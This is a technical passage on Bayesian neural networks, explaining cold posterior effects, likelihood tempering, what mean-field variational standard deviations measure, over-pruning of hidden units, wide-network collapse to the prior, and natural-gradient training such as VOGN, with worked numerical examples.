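Wenzel and colleagues first checked whether their sampling was accurate. On artificial data generated from the network's own prior, their sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and both did best at T = 1. On the real datasets, temperatures below 1 remained best for every minibatch size they tried. They had more doubts about the prior, a Gaussian with variance 1 on every weight. A typical image network drawn from it assigned most CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, which is unrealistic. But temperatures below 1 still did best when they changed the prior's variance.

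Izmailov and colleagues attributed the effect largely to data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped versions of each image. They saw little sign of the effect in their own sampling, which used no augmentation, and it disappeared when they ran Wenzel and colleagues' image experiment without augmentation. However, augmentation cannot be the whole explanation, because the film-review network did not use it.

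Aitchison argued that the usual likelihood is wrong because the builders of standard image datasets exclude ambiguous images. Suppose S people label each image, and it enters the dataset only if they all agree. The probability of the recorded label is then the probability of one person giving it, raised to the power S. The usual likelihood omits this power, and a temperature of about 1/S restores it.

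Aitchison tested this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, each labeled by about 50 people. Training on one label per image produced a strong cold posterior effect, and training on all the labels almost removed it. Using all the labels also makes the likelihood about 50 times stronger, which is nearly the same as tempering. Aitchison acknowledged this but argued that Bayesian inference should use all the labels anyway. In another test, he added random errors to the labels, and the effect disappeared and then reversed.

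Noci and colleagues compared these explanations. They found that augmentation, artificial curation or a poor prior could each produce the effect on its own, though the effect did not appear on a real curated dataset. To test the prior, they trained on random subsets of different sizes, since the prior has more influence when there are fewer examples. Aitchison's theory predicts the same best temperature for every subset, while a bad prior should make the effect stronger on smaller subsets. They concluded that the results strongly linked the effect to the prior, but they did not expect a single cause or a simple fix.

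For Bayes by Backprop, the approximation is another likely cause of the cold posterior effect. Cheng and colleagues used no augmentation and varied the temperature from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. Bayes by Backprop and IVON showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, while methods that represent the posterior by a set of separate networks depended less on temperature. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) explains cooling as a correction for errors in the mean-field approximation. Cooling did not make Bayes by Backprop and IVON competitive in Cheng and colleagues' comparison, where they were the weakest methods even at their best temperatures. The tuning budget was limited, so each method may be capable of better results.

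The effect also appears in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested five temperatures on a set of simple video games, with 50 runs of each, and scores were higher at lower temperatures. This is more surprising than the image results because the agent starts with little data and relies on its uncertainty to decide what to try.

This makes the size of a learned σ harder to interpret. Choosing the temperature that gives the best validation accuracy also sets the scale of σ. In the quadratic approximation, cooling to T = 0.01 makes σ about ten times smaller with no new data.

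### Learning the prior

Learning σp from the training data would avoid having to choose it. With a Gaussian prior, the KL term is smallest when σp² equals the average of σ² + μ² over the weights. Blundell and colleagues tried learning the prior's parameters by gradient descent and got worse results. They suggested that a few prior parameters can change much faster than millions of means and standard deviations, so the prior quickly fits the weights' initial values and then keeps the weights near them. If the initial means have a typical size of 0.03 and σ is tiny, the best σp is about 0.03, which makes the pull towards zero about 1,100 times stronger than with σp = 1.

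Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, found a problem in the objective itself. They studied networks with far more weights, D, than training examples, N, using a simpler q in which all weights share one σ. For a regression model with prior variance 1, they proved that the best shared variance is

σ² = D/(D + C)

where C depends on the data and stays roughly constant as D grows. With enough weights, σ² therefore approaches the prior variance of 1, however informative the examples are.

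To fix this, they multiply the log-likelihood by D/N, which is tempering with T = N/D. The best variance becomes 1/(1 + C/N), which no longer tends to 1 as D grows. To test this, they fine-tuned a pretrained image network with over a million weights on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 28.6% with the standard objective and 87.3% with the reweighted one.

The reweighting also made it practical to learn the prior's variance. Harvey and colleagues recalculated the variance every epoch from an exact formula. Training this way on the full CIFAR-10 training set took 2.2 hours, including the search for a learning rate, while searching a grid of fixed values took 88.5 hours and reached comparable accuracy. They expect the method to work with a separate σ for each weight but did not test this. In their regression example, the method underestimated the uncertainty far from the data.

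In *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026) show that this kind of tempering cannot fully repair the approximation, at least in a simple case. They analysed linear networks with one hidden layer, keeping the data fixed while the layer grows wider. Without tempering, the KL penalty for any given non-zero prediction grows with the square root of the width, but the improvement in fit stays the same. Beyond a certain width, the best solution sets every mean to zero, and the network's predictions no longer reflect the data.

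They then let the temperature fall with the width as T = τ/width^c, where τ and c are constants. As the width grows, the predictions approach these limits:

| c | Mean prediction | Variance of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Zero, as under the prior | Same as the prior |
| 1/2 | Between zero and least squares if τ is small enough, otherwise zero | Same as the prior |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Least squares | Same as the prior |
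| 1 | Least squares | Between zero and the prior's |
| Above 1 | Least squares | Zero |

Least squares means the best fit to the data without using the prior. The right choice of τ recovers the exact posterior's mean at c = 1/2 or its variance at c = 1, but no choice recovers both. In a simulation with 40 examples, the exact posterior for one test input had mean 1.026 and variance 0.25. Tempering to match the mean gave a variance near the prior's value of 0.5. When the variance was matched instead, the mean was about 2.05, twice the correct value. The D/N weighting of Harvey and colleagues corresponds to c = 1.

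When c is between 1/2 and 1, the network's average prediction fits the data as well as least squares can, but the weights in all but one of its hidden units keep their prior variances. Accurate predictions from a tempered network, as from one stopped early, are therefore not evidence that its σ values reflect the data.

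## What a learned standard deviation measures

The formula 1/σ² = 1/σp² + λ in the previous section assumes a quadratic loss. With a Gaussian prior, a more general version holds for any smooth loss and shows what a trained σ measures.

Let L be the loss over the whole training set. When σ changes, the KL term changes at the rate −1/σ + σ/σp². The expected loss changes at the rate E_q[ε ∂L/∂w], because w = μ + σε. Since ε is Gaussian, integration by parts turns that average into σ E_q[∂²L/∂w²]. At the optimum the two rates add up to zero, and dividing by σ gives

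1/σ² = 1/σp² + E_q[∂²L/∂w²]

A weight's precision is therefore the prior's precision plus the expected curvature of the loss in that weight. *The Bayesian Learning Rule* (Khan and Rue, 2021) derives this condition in matrix form, counting the prior's penalty as part of the loss. Several optimisers use this condition to set σ directly.

The curvature in this formula is an average over q, which can differ a lot from the curvature at the mean. Suppose L = w⁴, σp = 1, and q is centred on the best value, w = 0. The curvature is 12w², which is zero at the mean, and using that value would give σ = 1. But the average curvature over q is 12σ², and solving 1/σ² = 1 + 12σ² gives σ = 0.5. The average can also be negative, which makes σ larger than σp.

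A small σ thus means that the loss rises quickly when this weight alone moves, not that the weight's value is correct. In linear regression, the curvature for a weight is the sum of its squared inputs divided by the noise variance. This doesn't depend on the targets, so replacing every target with a random number would change the means but leave every σ unchanged. Including every training example twice would double the curvature and shrink σ by up to 29%, even though the copies add no new information. In deeper networks, the targets do affect the curvature, through the network's errors and predictions.

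### Two weights on the same input

A small σ also doesn't mean that the data determine the weight's value. Suppose a unit has two weights, w₁ and w₂, on inputs that are always equal, such as two pixels with the same brightness in every image. The training set has 99 examples in which both inputs are 1, the output noise has variance 1, and each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The output depends only on w₁ + w₂, so the data constrain only this sum, with a precision of 99.

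The curvature for each weight is 99, and adding the prior's precision of 1 gives a mean-field variance of 1/100. This model is simple enough to compute the exact posterior as well:

| Quantity | Mean-field variance | Exact variance |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ or w₂ alone | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| w₁ + w₂ | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| w₁ − w₂ | 0.02 | 2 |

The data contain no information about the difference between w₁ and w₂, so its exact posterior variance stays at the prior's value of 2. Almost any plausible value of w₁ fits the data if w₂ makes up the rest of the sum. The mean-field approximation gives w₁ a standard deviation of 0.1, while the exact posterior gives 0.71.

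The variance of 0.01 is the conditional variance of w₁, which is how uncertain we would be about w₁ if we already knew w₂. The marginal variance, 0.50, is the uncertainty about w₁ when w₂ is unknown too. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives the general rule for Gaussian distributions: one divided by a variable's diagonal entry in the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix) is its variance given all the other variables. The best mean-field Gaussian has these conditional variances. By the law of total variance, the marginal variance is the conditional variance (0.01) plus the variance of the conditional mean (0.49), and mean-field leaves out the second term.

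If the exact posterior is Gaussian, σ² therefore never overestimates the marginal variance. Margossian and Saul (2023) prove this in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* and show that σ² is too small for at least one variable whenever any two are correlated. On several non-Gaussian posteriors, they found that σ² was too small on average, but not for every variable.

This error can have almost no effect on the variational objective. Margossian and Saul consider a posterior in which every pair of variables has the same positive correlation. When that correlation is 0.9 and there are many variables, each mean-field variance is about a tenth of the exact one. Yet for 1,000 variables, their formulas give a KL divergence from q to the exact posterior of only about 4, or 0.004 per variable. A nearly optimal value of the objective is therefore not evidence that the individual σ values are right.

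The difference between the two variances also affects the signal-to-noise ratio, |μ|/σ. If the targets in the two-weight example average 1, both means are about 0.5 and both mean-field ratios are about 5, so each weight appears clearly different from zero. With the exact marginal standard deviation, the ratio is only 0.7, because w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 would fit just as well. Which ratio is more useful depends on the purpose. The mean-field ratio is useful for deciding whether to delete w₁ and leave w₂ unchanged, because that would halve the prediction.

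Some approximations keep part of the correlation between weights. In the two-matrix construction from *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, weights in the same row or column vary together because they share some of their parameters. This method detected unfamiliar inputs substantially better than mean-field and was often better calibrated.

### From weights to predictions

In the table above, mean-field underestimates the variance of each weight but overestimates the variance of their sum, which is the prediction. Odgers and colleagues proved that this pattern holds generally in linear regression with known noise and the same Gaussian prior on every weight. In that setting, mean-field gives the correct means, so only its variances are wrong.

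Their argument starts from the axes of the exact posterior, the directions in which its uncertainties are independent. In the two-weight example, the variance for a unit-length step is 0.005 along the direction of the sum and 1 along the direction of the difference. Each weight lies halfway between these directions. Its exact marginal variance is their ordinary average, 0.50, while its mean-field variance is their harmonic mean:

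1 / (½ × 1/0.005 + ½ × 1/1) ≈ 0.01

Small values have the most influence on a harmonic mean, but the mean is never below the smallest value. The mean-field variance is therefore too small in poorly determined directions and too large in the best-determined one.

Odgers and colleagues also showed that the ratio of mean-field to exact variance always averages 1 over the axes. In the example, the ratios are 1.99 and 0.01. A model that underestimates the variance in many directions must therefore greatly overestimate it in the rest.

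A mean-field linear model tends to be underconfident on inputs like its training data, where most predictions are made, and overconfident on others. Training inputs vary most in the directions in which the data determine the weights best, so when test inputs are distributed like the training inputs, the average predictive variance under mean-field is at least as large as the exact one. When test inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, it is no larger than the exact one.

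The overestimate grows with the number of weights. Suppose a unit has K equal inputs, scaled so that its prediction has a prior variance of 1 whatever the value of K, and the data again add a precision of 99. The mean-field variance is 1/(1 + 99/K), both for each weight and for the prediction:

| Number of weights | Mean-field variance of the prediction | Exact variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
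| 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

This has the same form, D/(D + C), as Harvey and colleagues' formula for a shared σ. In the limit, the predictions keep the prior's variance even though the data determine them precisely. Odgers and colleagues proved this for training inputs that all lie on one diagonal line. With 1,024 weights, their mean-field predictions were already almost indistinguishable from the prior's.

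Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues had found the same collapse in a similar model and traced it to the KL term (*On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, 2022). With 100 weights, a mean-field Gaussian could match the exact predictive variance by giving every weight a variance of 0.01. That would add about 1.8 per weight to the KL term, 181 in total, but would lower the expected loss by only 49 relative to keeping the prior variance. The exact posterior narrows in only one direction, so it adds the 1.8 only once.

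Kurle and colleagues call the excess, here about 179, the invariance gap. It comes from the 99 directions in which the weights can shift without changing the prediction. The gap disappears if q equals the prior, so optimising the objective pushes q back towards the prior. The objective is at fault, because a mean-field q that predicts well exists but is not the optimum. Kurle and colleagues could calculate the gap and correct for it in linear regression, but had no efficient way to do so for neural networks.

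### Cooling as a correction

These results suggest one reason cold posteriors help. In linear regression, cooling multiplies every mean-field variance by the temperature T. A T of about 0.5 corrects the variance of the sum in the two-weight example, and the model with 100 weights needs a T of about 0.02. But no single temperature corrects every variance, since the difference between the two weights needs T = 100, a warm posterior.

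In simulations with 1,024 weights, Odgers and colleagues found that mean-field at T = 1 predicted far worse than the single most probable set of weights. Setting T too low worsened predictions much less than setting it too high. For inputs at right angles to the training data, the best temperature was about 1, because the exact posterior keeps the prior's variance there too.

They then ran tests on regression datasets from the public UCI repository. The model was linear in 500 fixed functions of the inputs, so they could still compute the exact posterior. They sorted each dataset by one feature and held out part of the range as unfamiliar data. Then they looked for the temperature at which the mean-field predictions came closest to the exact ones. Across 15 random splits and several measures of closeness, that temperature was below 1 for the training data and for similar test data. It was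 higher for the unfamiliar data, often above 1.

In the UCI tests, cooling brought mean-field predictions closer to exact Bayesian ones, which doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. The mean-field explanation also can't account for the results of Wenzel and colleagues, who found the cold posterior effect with a sampler that makes no mean-field assumption. Odgers and colleagues present it as an addition to the existing explanations.

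The theorems apply only to linear regression, and the evidence for neural networks is preliminary. Odgers and colleagues used IVON to train two two-layer networks, one with 16 units per layer and one with 512, on points from a sine curve. Both fitted the points reasonably well on average, but the larger network had much wider uncertainty bands where there was data. In a comparable regression test, increasing the number of fixed functions from 16 to 1,024 barely changed the exact posterior's predictions but widened the mean-field bands. The network experiment had no exact posterior for comparison, so it doesn't establish that the larger network's bands are too wide.

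### Rescaling a hidden unit

Even with a perfect optimiser, the size of σ depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Many networks use ReLU units, which output the sum of their weighted inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by 10 makes its output 10 times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change, so the network still computes the same function.

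The curvatures do change. An incoming weight now has to move 10 times as far to have the same effect, so its curvature is 100 times lower. For an outgoing weight the curvature is 100 times higher. If both weights start with a mean of 0.5 and a curvature of 10,000, and σp = 1, the formula for σ gives:

| Weight | μ | Curvature | σ | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either weight, before | 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 50 |
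| Incoming, after | 5 | 100 | 0.10 | 50 |
| Outgoing, after | 0.05 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 50 |

Two weights that had equal σ values now have σ values that differ by a factor of 100, although the function and the data have not changed. Raw σ values therefore cannot be compared across layers. The signal-to-noise ratio largely avoids this problem because μ and σ scale together. They do not scale together when the prior mostly determines σ, because the width of the prior does not scale with the weights.

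An experiment on a large image network fits this reasoning. In *Bootstrap Your Own Variance* (2023), Turishcheva, Ramapuram and colleagues used Bayes by Backprop to train a vision transformer on ImageNet's more than one million photographs, without using the labels, and compared three priors. The average σ in each layer differed greatly between priors, but the signal-to-noise ratios changed similarly during training, particularly for two priors with the same width but different means.

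The prior may not settle the scale in practice, even though weight decay penalises some scalings more than others. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* proves that exactly one rescaling of a network minimises the sum of its squared weights. But small image networks trained with weight decay never reached that scaling, so their scales still depended on how training had gone. Those networks had one value for each weight, and a similar test with Bayes by Backprop could give a different result.

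Rescaling causes another difficulty, which dividing by σ does not remove. In the network w₁ × ReLU(w₂x), the weights (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) give the same function, as does every positive pair whose product is 1. These pairs form a curve, but a Gaussian spreads along straight lines. Moving from (1, 1) along the tangent to (1.5, 0.5) changes the function, because the product falls to 0.75.

Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, measured the damage for the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the trained weights whose covariance comes from the curvature of the loss there. On MNIST, networks sampled from it averaged 14.6% accuracy. Replacing the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights, which straightens the curves, raised this to 92.6%. A sampler that followed the curves reached 98.7%. Bayes by Backprop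 is less vulnerable because it averages the loss over its samples, so samples that fit badly push σ down during training.

### Reordering hidden units

Reordering hidden units does not change the network's output, and between two hidden layers it can put any weight in the place of any other. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* points out that the weights in such a layer therefore all have the same exact marginal posterior, so the full marginal variance cannot rank them. Their σ values differ because q settles near one ordering of the units, and the differences describe the weights only within that ordering.

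If q doesn't settle near one ordering, σ can be too large. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* demonstrates this by fitting one Gaussian to an equal mixture of two, each with a standard deviation of 1. The fit started at one peak. When the peaks were less than about 5 apart, it moved to the midpoint and widened, but at larger distances it stayed where it started. The paper also proves that equivalent peaks lie close together in wide networks with one hidden layer, which suggests that the problem gets worse with width.

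The paper addresses this by averaging q over every possible ordering of the units. Reordering does not change the function, so the predictions from a given q stay the same and only the KL term needs to change. The paper estimates the new term without going through all the orderings. Training this way gave better predictions and a better value of the objective than ordinary mean-field training. The method still learns one μ and one σ per weight, but placing q between equivalent peaks no longer improves the objective.

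## How the objective switches hidden units off

A network trained with the mean-field variational objective often uses only some of its hidden units. The rest contribute almost nothing to the predictions, even when they could have helped fit the data. Researchers call this over-pruning. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, traced it to the KL term, which falls sharply when a unit stops contributing.

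### What a switched-off unit saves

A hidden unit with 13 inputs and one output weight adds almost nothing to the prediction if the output weight has a mean of zero and a very small σ, because that weight multiplies the unit's output. The 13 incoming weights then have almost no effect on the fit to the data. Only the KL term still acts on them, and it moves them back to the prior, where they add nothing to the objective.

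The table gives the KL divergences when every weight has a N(0, 1) prior. They are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In the active unit, all 14 weights have μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1. In the switched-off unit, the output weight has μ = 0 and σ = 0.01.

| Weights | Active unit | Switched-off unit |
|---|---|---|
| 13 incoming weights | 25.1 | 0 |
| Output weight | 1.9 | 4.1 |
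| Total | 27.1 | 4.1 |

Switching the unit off reduces the KL penalty by 23 nats, so it improves the objective unless the unit was raising the log-likelihood by more than that. With 506 training examples, the threshold is about 0.045 nats per example. A useful unit's contribution to the log-likelihood grows in proportion to the number of examples, while its KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number, so over-pruning should be worst on small datasets.

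The output weight needs a small σ because the incoming weights have returned to the prior. The unit therefore outputs noise, and any variation in the output weight passes that noise on to the predictions. Suppose the square of the unit's output averages 0.8 and the noise in the targets has a standard deviation of 0.2. With 506 examples, the curvature for the output weight is 506 × 0.8/0.2², or about 10,000, which gives σ ≈ 0.01. Setting σ = 1 for the output weight would remove the last 4.1 nats of KL divergence but raise the expected loss by about 5,000.

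Holding all 13 incoming weights near zero with σ = 0.01 would also silence the unit, but it would add 53 nats to the KL term. Narrowing the single output weight adds far less. If a unit feeds many others, it needs a narrow outgoing weight for each one that is still active, so switching it off reduces the KL term by less.

A switched-off unit is hard to bring back. Trippe and Turner used tanh units, whose outputs follow an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. When the incoming weights come from the prior, the unit's output is negative as often as positive, so the data do not push the output weight's mean up or down. While that mean is zero, they do not push the incoming weights' means either. *Tackling Over-pruning in Variational Autoencoders* (2017) describes the same problem in variational autoencoders, which compress each input into a few random variables called latent units. Once a latent unit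 became inactive, it was almost impossible to revive.

### Experiments on small datasets

Trippe and Turner trained a network with 50 hidden units on Boston Housing, a dataset for predicting house prices from 13 measurements of each of 506 areas. By the end of training, 39 units had output weights concentrated at zero and incoming weights whose distributions matched the prior. The objective improved throughout training, but the predictions for the training data first improved and then got worse. The network was underfitting, since overfitting would have improved those predictions.

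To check whether a bad starting point caused this, they drew the weights of a 50-unit network from the prior, generated 5, 25 or 100 noisy data points from that network, and started q at the true weights with small variances. Many units still switched off as the variances grew, though fewer did with more data. Functions sampled from the trained q consisted of a few steps, one for each remaining unit. With so little data, the exact posterior would be wide for most output weights, whereas q was narrowly concentrated around zero for them.

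To see how much this matters for predictions, they compared three versions of q on six small regression datasets. One had fixed variances, with the noise level chosen on validation data. Another was the usual mean-field Gaussian with learned variances, and the last also learned the correlations within each layer. The scores are average log-likelihoods on test data, with standard errors, and higher is better:

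| Dataset | Fixed variances | Learned variances | Learned variances and correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.54 ± 0.07 | −2.62 ± 0.06 | −2.89 ± 0.03 |
| Concrete | −3.07 ± 0.03 | −3.00 ± 0.03 | −3.24 ± 0.01 |
| Energy | −0.58 ± 0.03 | −0.57 ± 0.04 | −1.16 ± 0.03 |
| Power | −2.78 ± 0.01 | −2.79 ± 0.01 | −2.83 ± 0.01 |
| Wine | −0.95 ± 0.02 | −0.97 ± 0.01 | −0.98 ± 0.01 |
| Yacht | −0.70 ± 0.08 | −1.00 ± 0.10 | −2.26 ± 0.02 |

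Fixed variances did better on four datasets and learned variances on two, concrete and energy. Most of these differences are about the size of the standard errors. The advantage for fixed variances is clear only on yacht, and concrete shows a weaker advantage for learned variances. Learning a separate σ for every weight helped surprisingly little, since a mean-field Gaussian can reproduce any fixed-variance solution and reach a better value of the objective.

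Adding correlations made the predictions worse still, even though the correlated version can reproduce any mean-field solution. Noisier gradients may be part of the reason, because Trippe and Turner could not use local reparameterisation with that version. They attribute the advantage of fixed variances to avoiding over-pruning, since a unit cannot switch off in this way if its σ values cannot change. That explanation fits the Boston network, but they did not test it separately on each dataset.

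### Wide networks return to the prior

The optimal mean-field solution can ignore the data if the network is wide enough. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that, for fully connected networks of any depth, the predictions under the optimal q approach those of the prior as the width grows and the dataset stays fixed. The exact posterior still fits the data in this limit.

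The theorem assumes a Gaussian likelihood with constant noise and a N(0, 1) prior on every weight. Each layer divides the sum over its M inputs by √M, which keeps the prior variance of the predictions about the same at any width. The activation function must have a bounded slope and be odd, meaning that reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. The theorem covers tanh, and a more general version covers the sigmoid. A bias on the final output can still learn the average target. For logistic and Student-t likelihoods, Coker and colleagues proved only that the mean and variance of the predictions approach the prior's.

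The proof begins with a limit on the KL term. Setting q equal to the prior makes the KL term zero, so the optimal q can have a larger one only if it improves the fit by at least as much. But the fit cannot become better than perfect. In the form that Kurle and colleagues give for N examples, the KL term is therefore at most

N × (prior variance of the prediction + average squared target) / (2 × noise variance)

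whatever the width. With 100 examples and the other three quantities equal to 1, the limit is 100 nats.

The KL term includes half the sum of the squared means, so limiting it also limits the means. In a network with one hidden layer and an odd activation, a unit affects the average prediction only if its output weight has a non-zero mean and so does its bias or at least one of its incoming weights. Because of the division by √M, the average prediction can be no larger than a constant times KL/√M, which shrinks to zero as the width grows. By a similar argument, the prediction variance approaches the prior's. With a Gaussian likelihood, the expected fit depends only on the mean and variance of the predictions, so the improvement in fit shrinks to zero, and the KL term does too.

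These bounds are too loose for networks of ordinary size, as Coker and colleagues acknowledge. For a typical input and a KL term of 100 nats, their bound guarantees an average prediction within 0.1 of zero only if the network has more than about 890,000 hidden units. In their experiments, the average prediction approached zero at much smaller widths. On a dataset of two points with targets −1 and +1, it was within about 0.01 of zero at widths above 1,000. The error of tanh networks also rose with width on several real and synthetic datasets.

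As the network gets wider, the variance of its predictions may approach the prior's more slowly than the mean does. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, an earlier workshop paper, tested widths from 125 to 32,000. The average predictions moved towards zero, but the variance was still far from the prior's.

ReLU networks are an exception to the theorem because ReLU is not odd. Moving all M output-weight means from 0 to 1/√M adds only half a nat to the KL term, since M × (1/M)/2 = 1/2. With an odd activation, this shift does not change the average prediction, because each unit's average output is zero when its incoming weights are at the prior. A ReLU unit's average output is positive and increases with the size of the input, so the same shift makes the average prediction a curve that does not flatten out as the network widens.

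Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset that lies close to such a curve, and a ReLU network about four million units wide fitted it. On the two-point dataset, an equally wide ReLU network stayed close to the prior. On other datasets, only some ReLU networks moved towards the prior as they widened, but the fit generally got worse.

### How many units the data need

Some units can switch off without loss because trained networks contain redundancy, but redundancy does not explain every case. Zhang and Randrianarisoa proved that in a linear network with one hidden layer and one output, at most one hidden unit has non-zero means at the optimum, with or without tempering. One unit can compute any function such a network can represent, so losing the others does not limit what the network can fit. Without tempering, however, the last unit also switches off once the width exceeds a threshold that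 grows with the square of the number of examples. The theorem describes the optimum, which gradient training may not reach.

The clearest evidence of redundancy in nonlinear networks comes from Rosa, Arbel and Nguyen (2026), in *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty*. They used a horseshoe prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. It gives each unit a learned scale that multiplies all its incoming weights. They reduced the KL penalty on these scales by a factor of a billion and left the rest of the KL term unchanged. On MNIST, networks of very different widths finished with similar numbers of active units:

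| Initial units per layer | Active in layer 1 | Active in layer 2 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26 | 29 | 97.8% |
| 200 | 32 | 24 | 97.7% |
| 800 | 36 | 19 | 97.9% |
| 1,600 | 31 | 15 | 97.7% |

About 30 units per layer are therefore enough for an error of around 2.3%. In 2015, Blundell and colleagues measured a lower error, 1.83%, for an ordinary network with 400 units per layer. The two studies trained their networks differently, but the missing units might still have improved the predictions. The method also differs from Bayes by Backprop with a Gaussian prior, which was less accurate on MNIST in the same study and, on a toy regression problem, struggled to recover a sine curve when the network was wide or there was little data.

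Trippe and Turner regard over-pruning as a flaw, and suggest that it may explain why Blundell and colleagues could delete most of their network's weights. Deleting a unit that is already off changes nothing, whether or not the unit could have helped fit the data. How well the network fits its training data is therefore more informative than how much of it can be deleted. The Boston network did not fit its training data well, and the 2017 work on autoencoders also found units switching off in models that underfitted.

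Tempering reduces how much over-pruning improves the objective. Multiplying the KL term by 0.1 cuts the saving in the 13-input example from 23 nats to 2.3. In a network with 1,000 weights for every training example, the D/N weighting of Harvey and colleagues would cut it a thousandfold. But more active units do not guarantee better results. In an autoencoder with 50 latent units, only 30 were active with the full KL term. Reducing the KL term activated more, but the generated images did not improve, because the model mainly used the extra capacity to model the regions close to training examples.

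A different prior can also help. *Structured Variational Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks with Horseshoe Priors* (2018) found that networks with a version of the horseshoe prior removed excess units and were less prone to underfitting than standard Bayesian networks. With a mean-field q, though, the amount of shrinkage varied greatly between random starting points. In *Collapsed Variational Bounds for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Tomczak, Swaroop and colleagues treated the prior's parameters as uncertain too, which substantially improved mean-field results on a variety of datasets, including with deep networks. Coker and colleagues' proof of collapse assumes a fixed prior, so it does not rule out good mean-field networks in general.

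### Reading σ in a switched-off unit

The weights of a switched-off unit can have both the smallest and the largest σ values in a network. In the 13-input example, the output weight has σ = 0.01 and the incoming weights have σ = 1. Ranking weights by σ would make the output weight look very reliable, although it is close to zero and the unit does nothing. The signal-to-noise ratio is zero for all 14 weights, so ranking by that ratio correctly identifies them as removable.

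A σ equal to the prior's is also ambiguous. Sometimes it is correct. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) describes directions among the first-layer weights that do not affect the likelihood, such as the weights on an always-black pixel, and the exact posterior also equals the prior along these directions. But σ also returns to the prior's value when a unit switches off or a wide network collapses, even if the data contain useful information.

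The σ values in the first layer can help distinguish these cases. An always-black pixel has σ values close to the prior's on its weights to every unit, while a switched-off unit has them on its weights from every input. These values cannot show whether the unit was redundant. Retraining with fixed variances or a lower temperature can provide some evidence. A better fit to both training and test data would suggest that the original training had switched off useful units.

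How much the data narrow a weight's distribution also depends on the width of the prior. Many researchers give output weights a prior variance of 1/M, where M is the number of hidden units, which has the same effect as dividing the sum by √M. With a curvature of 10,000, a switched-off unit's output weight in a 50-unit network has σ ≈ 0.010, far below the prior's 0.141. In a network of a million units with the same curvature, σ is ten times smaller, at 0.000995, but the data have barely changed it from the prior's 0.001.

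## Variances from curvature in large networks, and their effect on predictions

Bayes by Backprop passes the gradients for μ and ρ to an ordinary optimiser, as if μ and ρ were two sets of weights. This works on small networks but scales poorly. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019) used it to train LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Bayes by Backprop reached 64.6% accuracy in 800 epochs, while Adam reached 67.7% in 210. They could not use Bayes by Backprop to train two larger networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18.

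The methods that have done better on large networks calculate σ from a running estimate of each weight's curvature instead of following the gradient for σ.

### Natural gradients

The difficulty arises partly because weights differ greatly in curvature. Suppose one weight has a curvature of 10,000 and another has 10, including the prior's contribution. If gradient descent uses the same learning rate for both, the rate must stay below 0.0002, or the first weight will overshoot by more at every step. At that rate, the second weight covers only 0.2% of the remaining distance to its best value per step.

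Adam evens out the steps, but it ignores the fact that μ and σ together describe a distribution. Moving μ by 0.1 when σ = 1 barely changes q, since the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is 0.005 nats. The same move when σ = 0.01 gives a divergence of 50 nats. Natural-gradient methods measure a step by how much it changes q. For a mean-field Gaussian, this leads to two simple updates:

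μ ← μ − ασ² × (gradient of the objective for μ)

1/σ² ← (1 − r)/σ² + r × (1/σp² + curvature)

Here α is the learning rate and r is a number between 0 and 1. The factor σ² gives uncertain weights larger steps, so the two weights above would approach their best values at the same relative speed. The second update makes the precision, 1/σ², a running average that stops changing when it equals the prior's precision plus the expected curvature. This is also the condition for the optimum of Bayes by Backprop, so the two methods have the same optimum but approach it with different updates.

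Curvature-based updates can change σ much faster than plain gradient descent on ρ. In the earlier one-weight example, the correct precision is 5, and a starting σ of 0.0025 gives a precision of 160,000. With r = 0.1 and an exact curvature, σ reaches 0.049 after 57 steps, whereas plain gradient descent needed about 3,000 epochs to cover the same range. In a real network the curvature estimates are noisy, so r has to be far smaller.

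### VOGN

Osawa and colleagues used a natural-gradient method called Variational Online Gauss–Newton (VOGN). It squares the gradient of each example's loss, averages the squares over the minibatch, and uses the result as the curvature. Graves had used squared gradients for the same purpose in 2011.

VOGN squares each example's gradient before averaging, whereas Adam averages first. If one example has a gradient of +3 and another has −3, VOGN gets 9 and Adam gets 0. Both examples constrain the weight strongly, but only VOGN's estimate reflects this. With 50,000 training examples, an average square of 9 gives σ ≈ 0.0015.

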